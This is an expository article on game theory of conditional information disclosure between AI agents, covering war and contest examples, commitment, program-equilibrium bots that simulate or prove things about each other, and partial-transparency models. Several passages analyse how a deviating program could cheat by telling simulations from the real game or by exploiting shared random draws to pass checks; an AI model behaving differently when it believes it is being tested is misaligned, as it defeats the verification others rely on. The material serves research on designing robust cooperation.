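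In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) consider a sender who runs one test in public and may then run more in private, disclosing only the results it likes. If the audience knows the sender can run at most five extra tests, the sender can dispel suspicion by running five uninformative ones and disclosing them all. But if the audience doesn't know the maximum, the sender can never show that it isn't withholding results. In their example, the sender gets 0 when the audience thinks the chance of good news is below one third, 3 when it is above two thirds, and 2 in between. A sender whose public test leaves the chance at one half would like to test again in private and disclose only favorable results. An audience that suspects this will discount the public test too. Dai and colleagues have drug trials in mind, and they cite figures showing that only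 about 41 percent of trials with results due to the US regulator in 2018 and 2019 met the one-year deadline.

A more basic difficulty is that the same evidence may prove several things at once, including some the agent wants to keep secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite an example from Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura (1990) in which a firm keeps quiet to protect a secret technology, so its rivals never learn other facts that would have led to a better outcome. AI agents could face the same problem if they can prove something only by sharing source code, or the full parameters of a neural network that has no cleanly separated modules.

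### The war example in numbers

The two countries in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example have this problem, since inspectors who assess the army's strength also find its weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapted the example from a model in Slantchev and Tarar (2011). That paper, *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, defends the old idea that a crisis is more dangerous if the two sides disagree about which of them is stronger. The numbers below are illustrative.

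Let the whole territory be worth 1. Country 2 wins a war with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and country 1 thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the army is strong. War lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 1 offers country 2 a share of the territory, and they fight if country 2 refuses. Whether or not they fight, country 1 can attack one of the two places where the weak point might be. A hit lowers country 2's payoff by 0.15 and raises country 1's by somewhat less. A miss lowers country 1's payoff by more than a hit would raise it, so country 1 does not attack when the weak point is equally likely to be in either place.

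Fighting is worth 0.6 to a strong country 2 and 0.2 to a weak one. Country 1 can offer 0.6, which either would accept, and keep 0.4. Or it can offer 0.2, which only a weak country 2 would accept. With the low offer, country 1 has a 0.7 chance of keeping 0.8 and a 0.3 chance of fighting a strong country 2, which is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to country 1. That averages 0.62, more than the 0.4 it would keep with the high offer, so country 1 makes the low offer and a strong country 2 goes to war.

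The same comparison works for any numbers. Write $q$ for the chance that country 2 is strong, $p_S$ and $p_W$ for its chances of winning when strong and weak, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ for the costs of war. Country 1 prefers the low offer if

$$(1-q)(1-p_W+c_2)+q(1-p_S-c_1)\;>\;1-p_S+c_2,$$

which rearranges to

$$q<\frac{p_S-p_W}{p_S-p_W+c_1+c_2}.$$

Here the threshold is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, so country 1 risks war unless it thinks country 2 is at least twice as likely to be strong as weak.

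If a strong country 2 let the inspectors in, country 1 would raise its offer to 0.6 but would also know where to attack, and country 2 would end up with 0.45. Country 2 does better to fight for 0.6. A weak country 2 would end up with even less after an inspection, 0.05 instead of 0.2.

Country 1 can't force the truth out by being suspicious of silence, the way the buyers did, because it can attack only one location. There is always a location it attacks no more than half the time, and a country whose weak point is there does better to stay silent. In the terms of Hagenbach and colleagues, the arrows form a loop, because a strong country whose weak point is at the first location would like to pass for one whose weak point is at the second, and vice versa.

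Conditional disclosure solves the problem. Country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1's device rules out the attack and gives country 2 a share of 0.7 if its army is strong. A strong country 2 then gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, without a war.

Whether country 1 gains depends on what the deal gives a weak country 2. If a weak country 2 still gets 0.2, country 1 keeps 0.8 against a weak country and 0.3 against a strong one. That averages 0.65, more than the 0.62 it had before. But the deal that DiGiovanni and Clifton describe gives country 2 a share equal to its chance of winning, whether it is strong or weak. Country 1 then keeps 0.7 or 0.3, an average of 0.58, and would have been better off without the inspection.

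| | Country 1, on average | Country 2, if strong | Country 2, if weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 0.62 | 0.60, by fighting | 0.20 |
| Conditional disclosure, weak share unchanged | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Conditional disclosure, shares equal to chances of winning | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The deal that gives country 1 only 0.58 is still an equilibrium, because country 2's device can threaten to reject every offer if country 1 refuses to sign. That would mean war against both types and an average of 0.48 for country 1. Country 1's device can also threaten to offer nothing and attack one of the two places at random, which would leave a strong country 2 with 0.525 on average. The folk theorem therefore allows equilibria in which a strong country 2 gets less than the 0.6 it would get if neither side could commit.

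Commitments without proof would not secure peace in this example. If country 2 can only claim to be strong, a deal that rules out both war and attack must give strong and weak countries the same share, since a weak country would otherwise claim to be strong. That share must be at least 0.525, which a strong country can always secure, so country 1 would get at most 0.475. Country 1 would refuse, because it can get 0.48 even if country 2 rejects every offer. The margin is narrow and depends on the numbers chosen, but the example shows that the need to deter lies can rule out peace.

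### When a player can show one fact without another

If the inspectors could report on the army's strength and say nothing about the weak point, the countries would not need conditional disclosure. DiGiovanni and Clifton summarise which conditions are sufficient in different cases. The table below lists what each payoff requires in addition to being feasible and interim individually rational.

| | Players can prove only their whole type | Players can also prove part of it |
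|---|---|---|
| Conditional disclosure | nothing more | nothing more |
| Unconditional disclosure | full unraveling, or incentive compatibility | full unraveling, or incentive compatibility once some facts are out |

Incentive compatibility after some facts have been disclosed is a weaker requirement than incentive compatibility from the start, because the deal only has to discourage lies about what is still hidden. Suppose country 2 has proved how strong it is. The division of territory depends on strength, not on the location of the weak point, so country 2 gains nothing by lying about the location. Country 1 doesn't need to know the location either, because it can offer 0.6 to a strong country and 0.2 to a weak one, and either type will accept.

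With these payoffs, a strong country 2 is indifferent between proving its strength and staying silent, because country 1 offers it exactly what it could get by fighting. DiGiovanni and Clifton say instead that it would prefer to prove its strength in this case. All the savings from avoiding war go to country 1, whose average payoff rises to 0.68. Staying silent and fighting is therefore still an equilibrium, even though country 2 could prove its strength safely. A binding promise from country 1 of slightly more than 0.6 would make a strong country 2 prefer to prove its strength, but country 1 would have to make that promise before seeing the proof.

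In a similar example from *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026), the stronger types do have something to gain. A sender has a quality that it wants to reveal if it is high rather than low, and a second attribute that it prefers to hide whatever its value. If everyone says nothing, all types get about 0.71. High types get 1 if they prove only their quality, but −1 if they also reveal the second attribute. Full disclosure can still be an equilibrium if the audience always assumes the worst about anyone who is vague.

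Gieczewski and Titova rule out both this equilibrium and the one in which everyone is silent. They ask whether some group of types could announce a joint change of plan that only they are able and willing to join. The high types can, by showing their quality and keeping the second attribute private. Ideally, strength would be disclosed and weak points kept private in the same way. But the theory assumes that all types of sender want the same things, and in the war example a strong country values fighting more than a weak one does.

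Being able to prove part of the truth does not always help. DiGiovanni and Clifton take an example from *Information Sharing in Contests* (Kovenock, Morath and Münster, 2015). Two firms bid for a prize, such as a contract. The higher bid wins, but both firms pay what they bid. Each firm privately knows what the prize is worth to it, and the two values are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Before bidding, a firm may prove its value.

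Neither firm chooses to disclose its value. In the equilibrium without disclosure, a firm that values the prize at $s$ bids $s^2/2$ and expects to make $s^2/2$, which is 0.32 for a firm with a value of 0.8. If only that firm proved its value, its rival could adapt to the disclosed value while keeping its own hidden. In the resulting equilibrium, the disclosing firm expects to make $s\,e^{-1/s}$, or about 0.23. Kovenock and colleagues show that sharing leaves a firm worse off whatever the other firm does.

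Even an agreement to exchange values would not make these firms richer. When both values are public, the firm with the higher value earns the difference between the two values on average, and the other earns nothing. A firm with a value of 0.8 again earns 0.32 on average. Kovenock and colleagues find that firms with independent values may still agree to share them as an industry, and that they then spend less on bids. In this example, that saving is offset because the prize goes more often to the firm that values it less.

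The firms would do better if their devices also controlled the bids. Suppose each device discloses its owner's value only to a device bound to the same plan. The firm with the higher value then bids a token amount, say 0.01, and the other bids nothing. A firm with a value of 0.8 wins four times in five and makes 0.79 per win, for an average of 0.63. The plan would fail without proof of the values, since either firm would claim the higher value to win the prize for almost nothing.

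The firms also have a simpler option that requires no disclosure, which is to bind themselves to bid nothing and let a coin toss decide the winner. The two firms together make 1/3 on average in the original contest, 1/2 with the coin toss and almost 2/3 with the token bid. But a firm with a value of 0.3 expects 0.15 from the coin toss and less than 0.09 from the token bid, so firms that don't value the prize highly would prefer the coin toss. Technically, only the coin toss is efficient, because a smaller token would always slightly improve the token-bid plan. Conditional disclosure gives the firms a larger total here than the coin toss does, and the firms with high values get the benefit.

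An appendix to the earlier version of DiGiovanni and Clifton's paper gives another case, in which a village's warriors are camped somewhere on a mountain, with tougher warriors camped higher up. An invader wants to land close to the warriors, and the village wants it to land as far from the houses as possible. The village can prove anything it likes about the camp's position, but in the equilibrium the appendix describes, it does so only if the camp is above a certain height. Villages with lower camps stay silent because the invader then lands higher up than it would if it knew the camp's position. These silent villages also reject the invader's demand, so there is a fight about 62 percent of the time. In some of these fights, both sides would have preferred a settlement, but the village's incentive to lie rules it out.

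### Commitment when only one side is informed

In the war example, only country 2 has a secret, and it could manage without a device if country 1 committed first. Suppose country 1 publicly binds itself to give country 2 0.7 if it proves that its army is strong, to offer 0.2 otherwise, and never to attack. A strong country 2 can then safely prove its strength. Its disclosure is still conditional, because it decides whether to disclose after seeing country 1's commitment.

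*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) summarises a line of research, beginning with Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), that identifies conditions under which the party receiving evidence gains nothing from committing to how it will respond. The war example does not meet these conditions, since the promise raises country 1's average from 0.62 to 0.65.

Economists have also studied commitment by the informed party, called the sender. In information design, or Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits in advance to a rule for what it will reveal in each case. Unlike conditional disclosure, the rule doesn't depend on what the other side has committed to. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, predict that this kind of commitment increases the information conveyed when the sender can't prove what it says, because it makes the sender's statements believable.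 They predict that it reduces the information conveyed when the sender can prove what it says, because it lets the sender hold back some facts that unraveling would otherwise bring out.

Often the sender can withhold private information without any commitment. Ali and colleagues consider a buyer who can prove facts about how much it values a product before a monopolist sets the price. If the buyer proved its exact value, the monopolist would charge that full amount, so the buyer is under no pressure to disclose everything.

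Suppose the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A seller who learns nothing charges 0.5, and the buyer gains 0.125 on average. If the buyer shows only whether its value is above or below 0.5, the seller still charges 0.5 in the upper half but 0.25 in the lower half, so more buyers purchase the product and the average gain rises to about 0.156. No buyer has a reason to say anything else if the seller assumes that any other statement comes from a buyer with the highest value consistent with it. The best disclosure rule that a buyer could commit to would raise its average gain to 0.25. Ali and colleagues prove that equilibria without commitment can get arbitrarily close to that gain.

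Their result requires that full disclosure never strictly benefits the sender and that types vary continuously. The war example shows why continuity matters. Suppose inspectors can report only strength, and country 2 could commit to proving its weakness in 11 of every 14 cases in which it is weak, and to staying silent otherwise. A silent country 2 would then be strong with probability two thirds, which is just enough for country 1 to offer 0.6. Country 2 would average 0.38, compared with 0.32 when it reveals nothing. Without the commitment, country 2 would never admit weakness, because it would get 0.6 by staying silent and 0.2 by admitting it. With a continuous range of types, a sender can get almost the same effect by sorting neighbouring types into different groups, so that no single type has to behave in two different ways.

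When an inspection also exposes the weak point, the same rule gives country 2 an average of just under 0.30. The best rule it could commit to is never to admit anyone. Only a condition on country 1's behaviour can stop the attack, so country 2 can't prevent it by committing only to its own disclosures.

Commitment may add slightly more when the other side has only a few actions to choose from. In *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026), a seller's product has a quality between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely. The buyer takes the product with an add-on if it expects the quality to be at least 0.75, the product alone if it expects at least 0.5, and nothing otherwise. If the seller earns 1 from the product with the add-on and 0.6 from the product alone, full disclosure gives it 0.4 on average. By grouping good and bad qualities together, the seller can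 reach about 0.609 in equilibrium, and committing to a rule would raise this only to about 0.613.

The difference is small. The committed seller recommends the product alone for all qualities between about 0.17 and 0.83. Without the commitment, a seller whose quality was above 0.75 would prove it and sell the bundle, so one recommendation could no longer cover the whole range. Titova and Zhang (2025) give a general condition for cases like this, where the sender cares only about what the other side does. According to *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, the sender can do as well without commitment exactly when some optimal rule involves no randomness and never gives the sender a reason to reveal everything instead.

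Commitment matters far more when the sender can make later disclosures depend on what the receiver does first. Tang and Subramanian (2024), in *Information Compression in Dynamic Information Disclosure Games*, give a two-stage example. At each stage, the sender privately sees whether the state is 0 or 1, and the receiver then chooses an action. Two actions suit each state, and either of the others gives both players −1,000. In the first stage, one of the suitable actions gives the receiver 500 and the sender 1, and the other gives the receiver 1 and the sender 1.01. In the second stage, either suitable action gives both players about 1.

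Suppose the principal commits at the start to reveal the first state, and to reveal the second only if the receiver chooses the principal's favourite action in the first stage. A receiver who complies gets about 1 in each stage, or 2 in total. One who refuses gets 500 in the first stage but has to guess in the second, which loses about 499.5 on average and leaves a total of about 0.5, so the receiver complies. It ends up with 499 less than if the principal had simply revealed both states, and the principal gains 0.01.

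Without commitment, the threat would not be credible, because by the second stage both players want the receiver to know the state, and the principal would lose about 500 on average by withholding it. Tang and Subramanian compare the threat to an online map service that withholds directions from drivers who ignore its recommended route. They exclude such threats from their own model by letting the principal commit only one stage at a time. DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices rely on a similar threat, since they disclose nothing to a player who breaks the deal.

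## A program that discloses only to cooperators

The devices in DiGiovanni and Clifton's folk theorem accept only exact matches, so two agents may punish each other because their code is worded differently, even when their developers want the same thing. As an alternative, they propose a program that responds to what other programs do, but it sometimes discloses private information to a program that cheats.

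### Simulation that stops

A program can respond to another program's behaviour by simulating it and copying what it does. But if both players submit such a program, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this endless loop with a program called ε-GroundedFairBot. It cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's action.

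When two copies meet, each simulation has a chance ε of being the last. The chain therefore ends with probability 1, after (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, or 99 if ε is 0.01. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the one it simulated, so both cooperate in the real game. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move.

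Defecting against this program does not pay if ε is small. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 5 for a lone defector, 1 each for mutual defection), a player who defects with probability $p$ gets

$$3-(1-3\varepsilon)\,p-(1-\varepsilon)\,p^2$$

on average. This is never more than 3 as long as ε is at most one third. A player who always defects gets 1 + 4ε, or 1.04 if ε is 0.01.

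Private information complicates this, because a program now has to find out two things about its counterpart: whether it will disclose and how it will act. Each simulation can then start two more. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, works out what happens when a program simulates two others with probability 1 − ε. The chance $h$ that the whole tree of simulations ever ends is the smaller solution of

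$$h=\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)h^2,$$

which is ε/(1 − ε) for ε below one half. If ε is 0.01, the programs finish only about 1 percent of the time. Their case is a game with three players, but a program that runs a single counterpart twice has the same problem.

### Calls for disclosure and calls for action

DiGiovanni and Clifton call their program ε-GroundedFairSIRBot, where SIR stands for "strategic information revelation". A switch in its input determines whether the program returns an action or a decision about whom to disclose its owner's type to. Cooperating now means disclosing and then playing one's part of the target action profile.

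All the programs share random draws so that the simulations stop. The real game is at depth 1, the programs simulated there are at depth 2, and so on. At each depth $L$, a shared device draws a number $U_L$ between 0 and 1. A program at depth $L$ can read $U_L$ and the next draw, $U_{L+1}$. If a draw is low, meaning below ε, every program at that depth takes the same shortcut. With separate draws, the simulations would stop only if an ever-growing number of programs all got low draws at once.

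| Call | Draws | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Action | next draw low | makes truncated disclosure calls to the others; plays the target action if all disclose, otherwise punishes |
| Action | own draw low, next draw high | makes full disclosure calls; plays the target action if all disclose, otherwise punishes |
| Action | both high | makes full disclosure calls, then action calls; plays the target action if all disclose and cooperate, otherwise punishes |
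| Disclosure | own draw low | discloses to everyone |
| Disclosure | own draw high | makes disclosure and action calls; discloses to everyone if all disclose and cooperate |

If someone has failed to cooperate, the disclosure function still discloses to any player who discloses in return and is carrying out the punishment. This allows punishment in cases like the three firms with the shared account, where two of them can lock out a deviator only by showing each other their halves of the password. If the next draw is low, the function also discloses to any player who discloses in return, whatever else that player does.

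A truncated call runs another program's disclosure function but stops it as soon as it tries to run anything else. Oesterheld's program didn't need such calls because it could cooperate without any information about its counterpart. Here the target action may depend on everyone's type, so a program needs the types even when it takes the shortcut. A full call could set off another long chain, especially if the counterpart's program is unfamiliar. A truncated call always ends, and a copy of the program will pass it because a low draw makes the copy disclose without running anything.

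Programs cannot read the depth itself. If they could, a program could cheat by cooperating at depth 2, where other programs are checking on it, and defecting at depth 1, where the payoffs are real.

### One run with a copy and one with a cheat

Take two copies, A and B, with ε = 0.1, and suppose the first four draws are 0.62, 0.35, 0.04 and 0.07.

A's action call starts at depth 1. The next draw, 0.35, is high, so A runs B's disclosure function at depth 2. That function's draw is also high, so it runs A's disclosure and action functions at depth 3. The draw at depth 3 is 0.04, so A's disclosure function discloses immediately. The next draw, 0.07, is low, so A's action function makes a truncated disclosure call to B at depth 4. B's draw at depth 4 is low, so B discloses without running anything, and A's action function returns the target action. Since A's simulated calls disclose and return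 the target action, B's disclosure function at depth 2 discloses.

Back at depth 1, A still has to check B's action. B's action function at depth 2 reads the next draw, a low 0.04, makes a truncated call to A, and receives disclosure. The function then returns the target action, so A plays it too. The same steps with A and B swapped lead B to cooperate in the real game.

Now replace B with a cheat that always discloses its own type and always defects. A runs B's disclosure function, which discloses. The draw at depth 1 is high, so A also runs B's action function, which defects, and A punishes. A's own disclosure function finds the same defection and discloses nothing. (The pseudocode leaves open what counts as "carrying out the punishment" for a deviator. In a game between two players nobody else is there to help punish, so an implementation must make sure that B's defection doesn't qualify.)

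Different draws would have let the cheat through. If the first draw had been 0.06, A would have disclosed unconditionally and played the target action once it saw that B disclosed. If the second draw had been 0.06, A would have made only the truncated disclosure call, which the cheat passes.

Apart from a few early exits, the simulations continue until two draws in a row are low. That takes (1 + ε)/ε² draws on average, or 110 if ε is 0.1. Because the number of calls can double at each depth, a run 110 levels deep could involve around 10³³ calls. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the program halts but don't say how long it takes. Cooper and colleagues found the same rapid growth in calls with their own programs, whose average running time is infinite even though they halt with probability 1. Most of the calls are duplicates, though, and storing the results reduces the average running time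 to a polynomial in 1/ε. Storing results should also work here, since two players with two functions each make only a few distinct calls at any depth.

### What the leak costs

DiGiovanni and Clifton's second theorem puts a limit on what a cheat can gain. Take any payoffs that are feasible and interim individually rational, let ū be the highest payoff any player can get in the base game, and suppose all players but one submit the program. If the remaining player submits something else that halts whenever the programs it runs halt, its expected gain is at most

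$$\delta=\bar u\left((1-\varepsilon)^{-2}-1\right).$$

They call this a δ-Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that no type can gain more than δ by switching alone.

The bound comes from the first two draws. Both are high with probability (1 − ε)², and then the others punish a deviator, leaving it with no more than its equilibrium payoff $x$. Otherwise it gets at most ū. As DiGiovanni and Clifton show in the earlier version's appendix, its expected payoff is therefore at most

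$$\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^2\right)\bar u+(1-\varepsilon)^2x.$$

If payoffs are scaled so that none is negative, the gain is at most $(1-(1-\varepsilon)^2)\bar u$, a slightly tighter bound than δ. The table shows the tradeoff between losses from leaks and running time when ū is 1.

| ε | δ | Chance that the cheat gets through | Chance that a silent player sees the type | Average draws until two low ones in a row |
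|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.235 | 19% | 10% | 110 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 2.0% | 1% | 10,100 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.1% | about 1 million |

A small leak doesn't necessarily make cheating worthwhile. In the war example, country 1 gets 0.58 on average from the deal that gives country 2 a share equal to its chance of winning, and 0.48 if country 2 rejects every offer. Suppose ε is 0.1 and country 1 plans to take the inspection and then attack. The plan succeeds 19 percent of the time, in which case country 1 gets less than 0.15 above the deal's 0.58. Otherwise it gets 0.48. Its average is below 0.53, so it does better by keeping the deal. The leak matters more when the equilibrium gives some type barely more than it could get under punishment.

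The harm to the player who discloses is harder to bound. A player who discloses nothing is always punished in the game, but it still sees the other's type whenever the first draw is low. If it only wants the secret, it can keep trying. With an ε of 0.01 and new draws for each attempt, the chance of at least one leak in 100 attempts is 63 percent. The theorem covers only payoffs in the base game, so it leaves out any later use of the secret, such as exploiting a buyer's price limit in the next negotiation. An agent whose secret stays valuable after the game would therefore want a much smaller ε than the payoffs in a single game suggest, and the simulations would take correspondingly longer.

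### Two ways the guarantee can fail

Hiding the depth stops a cheat from recognising the real game directly, but the draws can reveal much of the same information. Cooper and colleagues describe a trust game that shows the danger. Player 1 has 3 dollars and can either keep them, leaving player 2 with nothing, or send them to player 2. Money sent doubles to 6 dollars, and player 2 then either keeps it all or returns 4 and keeps 2.

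Suppose player 1 submits ε-GroundedFairSIRBot, with sending and returning as the target and keeping the money as the punishment. Player 2's program keeps everything if its own draw is below one half and the next draw is above one half. Otherwise it returns the 4 dollars. In the real game, it keeps everything only if the second draw is above one half, but in the depth-2 simulation that player 1 relies on, it does so only if the second draw is below one half. So whenever player 2 keeps everything in the real game, its program returns the money in that simulation. Player 2 gets about 2.5 on average instead of 2. This gain of 0.5 exceeds δ, which is 0.12 for ε = 0.01 and a highest payoff of 6.

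The theorem's proof treats the deviator's behaviour in the simulation as its behaviour in the real game. This is correct only if the deviator's program ignores the draws, although the set-up allows programs to read them. Cooper and colleagues describe a construction in which programs can see each other's probabilities directly. On that reading, player 1's program would see that player 2's program is greedy a quarter of the time and would punish it. A practical version would need some way to enforce this.

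The other weakness is that truncated calls can lead the program to punish players who would have cooperated. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge this and describe the probability as low, but it is not low if the developers choose different values of ε. Suppose A uses 0.1, B uses 0.05 and their programs are otherwise identical. If the next draw is 0.07, it is below A's ε, so A makes a truncated call. The draw is above B's ε, so B tries to run A's program, the call cuts B off, and A punishes B.

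A punishment deep in the simulation also spreads upwards, because a program that finds its counterpart punishing will punish as well. The first draw below 0.1 after depth 1 mostly decides the outcome. If that draw is below 0.05, both programs cooperate. If it is between 0.05 and 0.1, at least one program punishes the other. The two cases are equally likely, so cooperation fails in about half of all games, and making both thresholds ten times smaller would not help.

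Developers would therefore need to agree on ε, a source of random draws and a target, but not on the text of the program. They would have to agree on much less than if the programs had to be exact copies, but on more than Oesterheld's original program requires, because two such programs cooperate even with different values of ε and independent draws. In an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld describes the need to coordinate on shared randomness as a drawback of extending his idea to more players.

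### Better simulations, or proofs

Cooper and colleagues' programs deal with occasional cheating by looking further back. Each program uses the shared draws to pick a time step, simulates every player at every earlier step, and then responds to the whole history. If ε is 0.01, there are 99 earlier steps on average, and a player who is greedy a quarter of the time would almost certainly have been greedy in at least one of them. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these programs. Given shared randomness, the programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than it could secure under punishment, including payoffs of 4 and 2 in the trust game.

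Simulation is less effective without shared randomness. In another example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if all cooperate. Pirate 1 gets 14 by cheating alone, but only 9 if both of the others hire a lawyer. Suppose pirate 1 uses private randomness to cheat three times in four. Each of the others can detect this in simulation, but they don't reliably detect it in the same games, so sometimes only one hires a lawyer, which is not enough. Pirate 1 then gets more than 10.6 on average. Cooper and colleagues show that no programs that rely only on simulating each other can sustain full cooperation in this game.

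They assume that everyone knows everyone's payoffs, and extending their programs to private information would take some work. Their programs treat another program's use of private randomness as a deviation, since hidden random choices make cheating hard to detect. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld considers a player who has to choose a password. Under this scheme, the player would have to use public randomness, so the others could work out the password, and only the threat of punishment would stop them from using it. A player's type is similar hidden information, and conditional disclosure is meant to keep it from players who might not be deterred.

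Programs can also look for proofs about each other instead of running each other. Critch, Dennis and Russell study such programs in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022). Their DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a proof, up to a maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

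Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the maximum proof length is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other does. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Let P be the statement that the two copies cooperate. Löb's theorem implies that if a proof system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. Reading the code is enough to establish that if P has a short enough proof, both copies will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. So P has a proof, and the copies find it.

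The same argument shows that two copies of a program will both defect if the program defects when it can prove that the other defects, and cooperates otherwise. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled an open question about what happens when a program of this kind meets DupocBot. They also wrote the theory in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

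Programs that use different methods can cooperate with each other, at least in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so developers would not all have to choose the same approach. Suppose a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates" plays against ε-GroundedFairBot. The proof is easy because ε-GroundedFairBot either cooperates outright or copies the other program's action, so both cooperate, as Oesterheld explains to Filan.

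A proof-based program never has to cooperate unconditionally to avoid an endless loop, so it would have no leak of size ε. It could disclose only after proving that its counterpart will disclose and play the target action, whatever the two agents' types are. Such a proof covers every possible value of the private data, so it needs only the strategy code. The argument from Löb's theorem seems to apply unchanged to two copies of the program. But the proofs about DupocBot, including Duclaux and colleagues' computer-checked ones, are for games without private information.

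| Approach | Main requirement | Result for games without private information | Result with private information |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-GroundedFairSIRBot | shared draws and the same ε | follows as a special case | equilibrium up to δ, if deviators ignore the draws |
| Cooper and colleagues' programs | shared draws | full folk theorem | none yet |
| DupocBot | code simple enough to prove things about | cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma | none yet |

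Simulation has the practical advantage of working on programs nobody understands. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, but that one can always run the network and see what it does.

### From pseudocode to real agents

Agents that use any of these programs still have to convince each other that the code they show is the code that will run. Machine-checked proofs about ordinary software help only partly with this, because they can rule out some of the faults that make software behave differently from what its text suggests. They do not show which software a counterpart has loaded, or help to hide private data or interpret a neural network.

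Private data raises a separate difficulty, because simulating an agent means running its program, and here the program's answers depend on its owner's type. If A's owner could run B's complete program on its own computer, it could test that program against an honest copy of ε-GroundedFairSIRBot, learn the type that B discloses, and then submit a program that cheats to the real game. The condition on disclosure would protect B's type only in the real game, when A's owner already knew it.

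If B showed only its strategy code, as DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest, A's owner could instead try that strategy on every type B might have. That is easy with the four types in the war example, but not when the private information is a company's entire records. They also suggest letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a sealed box.

A neural network's commitment may be hard to find because no line of code specifies when the network will disclose. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained agents could understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated. Simulating a network avoids having to read it, but shows only how it behaves in the situations tried. A network that could distinguish simulations from real games would defeat this check in the same way as a program that could detect its depth.

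DiGiovanni and Clifton leave open how to implement their program with machine learning, but they expect that learned strategies could replace the hard-coded decisions. They cite *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), in which Hutter trained pairs of agents that could predict each other's play. To prevent endless mutual prediction, each agent had to ignore its opponent with probability at least ε. Hutter used two learning methods that account for how the opponent is learning. The agents reliably learned to cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In a game of chicken, where each side wants the other to give way, they had much more trouble reaching a good outcome and sometimes reached the worst result for both. Agents that disclose their types would still face that kind of conflict, since they also have to agree on how to divide the gains.

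Later work has moved away from having one network read another. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that a network's parameters are too numerous and unstructured for another agent to interpret. They instead represent each agent's policy as source code. A language model reads the opponent's code and rewrites its own agent's code in response. After each round, it gets feedback on payoffs and on whether the code runs correctly. The method worked in several simple coordination games and in a grid world where agents gather food together. Readable code would also make it easier to keep an agent's strategy separate from its private data. Lin and colleagues did not test this, because the agents in their experiments could see the whole environment and had nothing to disclose.

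## Cooperation when agents see only part of each other's policy

The programs described so far read, run or prove things about each other's complete strategy code. Real agents will often have only partial information, such as a record of how the other agent behaved in tests, or the knowledge that both run on the same underlying model. Duclaux and colleagues, who also wrote the computer-checked proofs about DupocBot, model such partial views and ask how clear they must be for cooperation to last.

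### A blurred view of the other program

In this model, both players choose from the same finite set of programs, Σ. A transparency map turns each player's program into a belief, which is a probability distribution over Σ. The other player's program receives this belief instead of the code. If the belief always gives probability 1 to the program actually submitted, the model reduces to Tennenholtz's setting, where each program reads the other's exact text. If every program produces the same belief, the belief reveals nothing about the submitted program, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the base game.

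Programs also need a rule for acting on an uncertain belief. Duclaux and colleagues use a caution threshold α between 0 and 1. Given a belief μ, a program cooperates if

$$\sum_{\pi'\in\Sigma}\mu(\pi')\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[\text{it would cooperate with }\pi'\big]\;\ge\;\alpha .$$

With α = 0.8, for example, it cooperates only if it gives at least 80 percent probability to programs it would cooperate with.

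Suppose each player submits either Partner, which is meant to cooperate only with copies of itself, or Cheat, which always defects. The other side assigns probability 0.8 to the program actually submitted and 0.2 to the alternative. Partner cooperates if the probability that it faces a copy of itself is above the threshold α. If α is 0.7, Partner cooperates with a copy and defects against Cheat, so two Partners form a program equilibrium. If α is 0.9, Partner defects even against a copy, and if α is 0.1, it cooperates even with Cheat.

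If the two programs look exactly alike, every belief assigns probability 1/2 to each, and Partner has to treat them the same way whatever the value of α. It either defects against its own copy or cooperates with both, in which case a player gains by submitting Cheat.

### Deviations that nobody can see

Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this. They say that a player has undetectable deviations if it can always change what its program does without changing what the other player's program sees. More exactly, for any program π the player might submit, any belief μ that π might receive, and any action x, there must be another program that plays x when it receives μ and produces the same belief in the other player's program as π does.

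If both players have undetectable deviations, the pure program equilibria (those in which nobody randomises between programs) lead to exactly the same outcomes as the base game's pure Nash equilibria, where no player gains by changing its action alone. To see why, suppose two programs are in equilibrium, but player 1's action is not a best reply to player 2's. Player 1 could switch to a program that looks the same to player 2 but plays a best reply. Player 2's program would receive the same belief and take the same action, so player 1 would gain, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. Conversely, if two actions form an equilibrium of the base game, two programs that always play those actions are also in equilibrium, however much the players can see.

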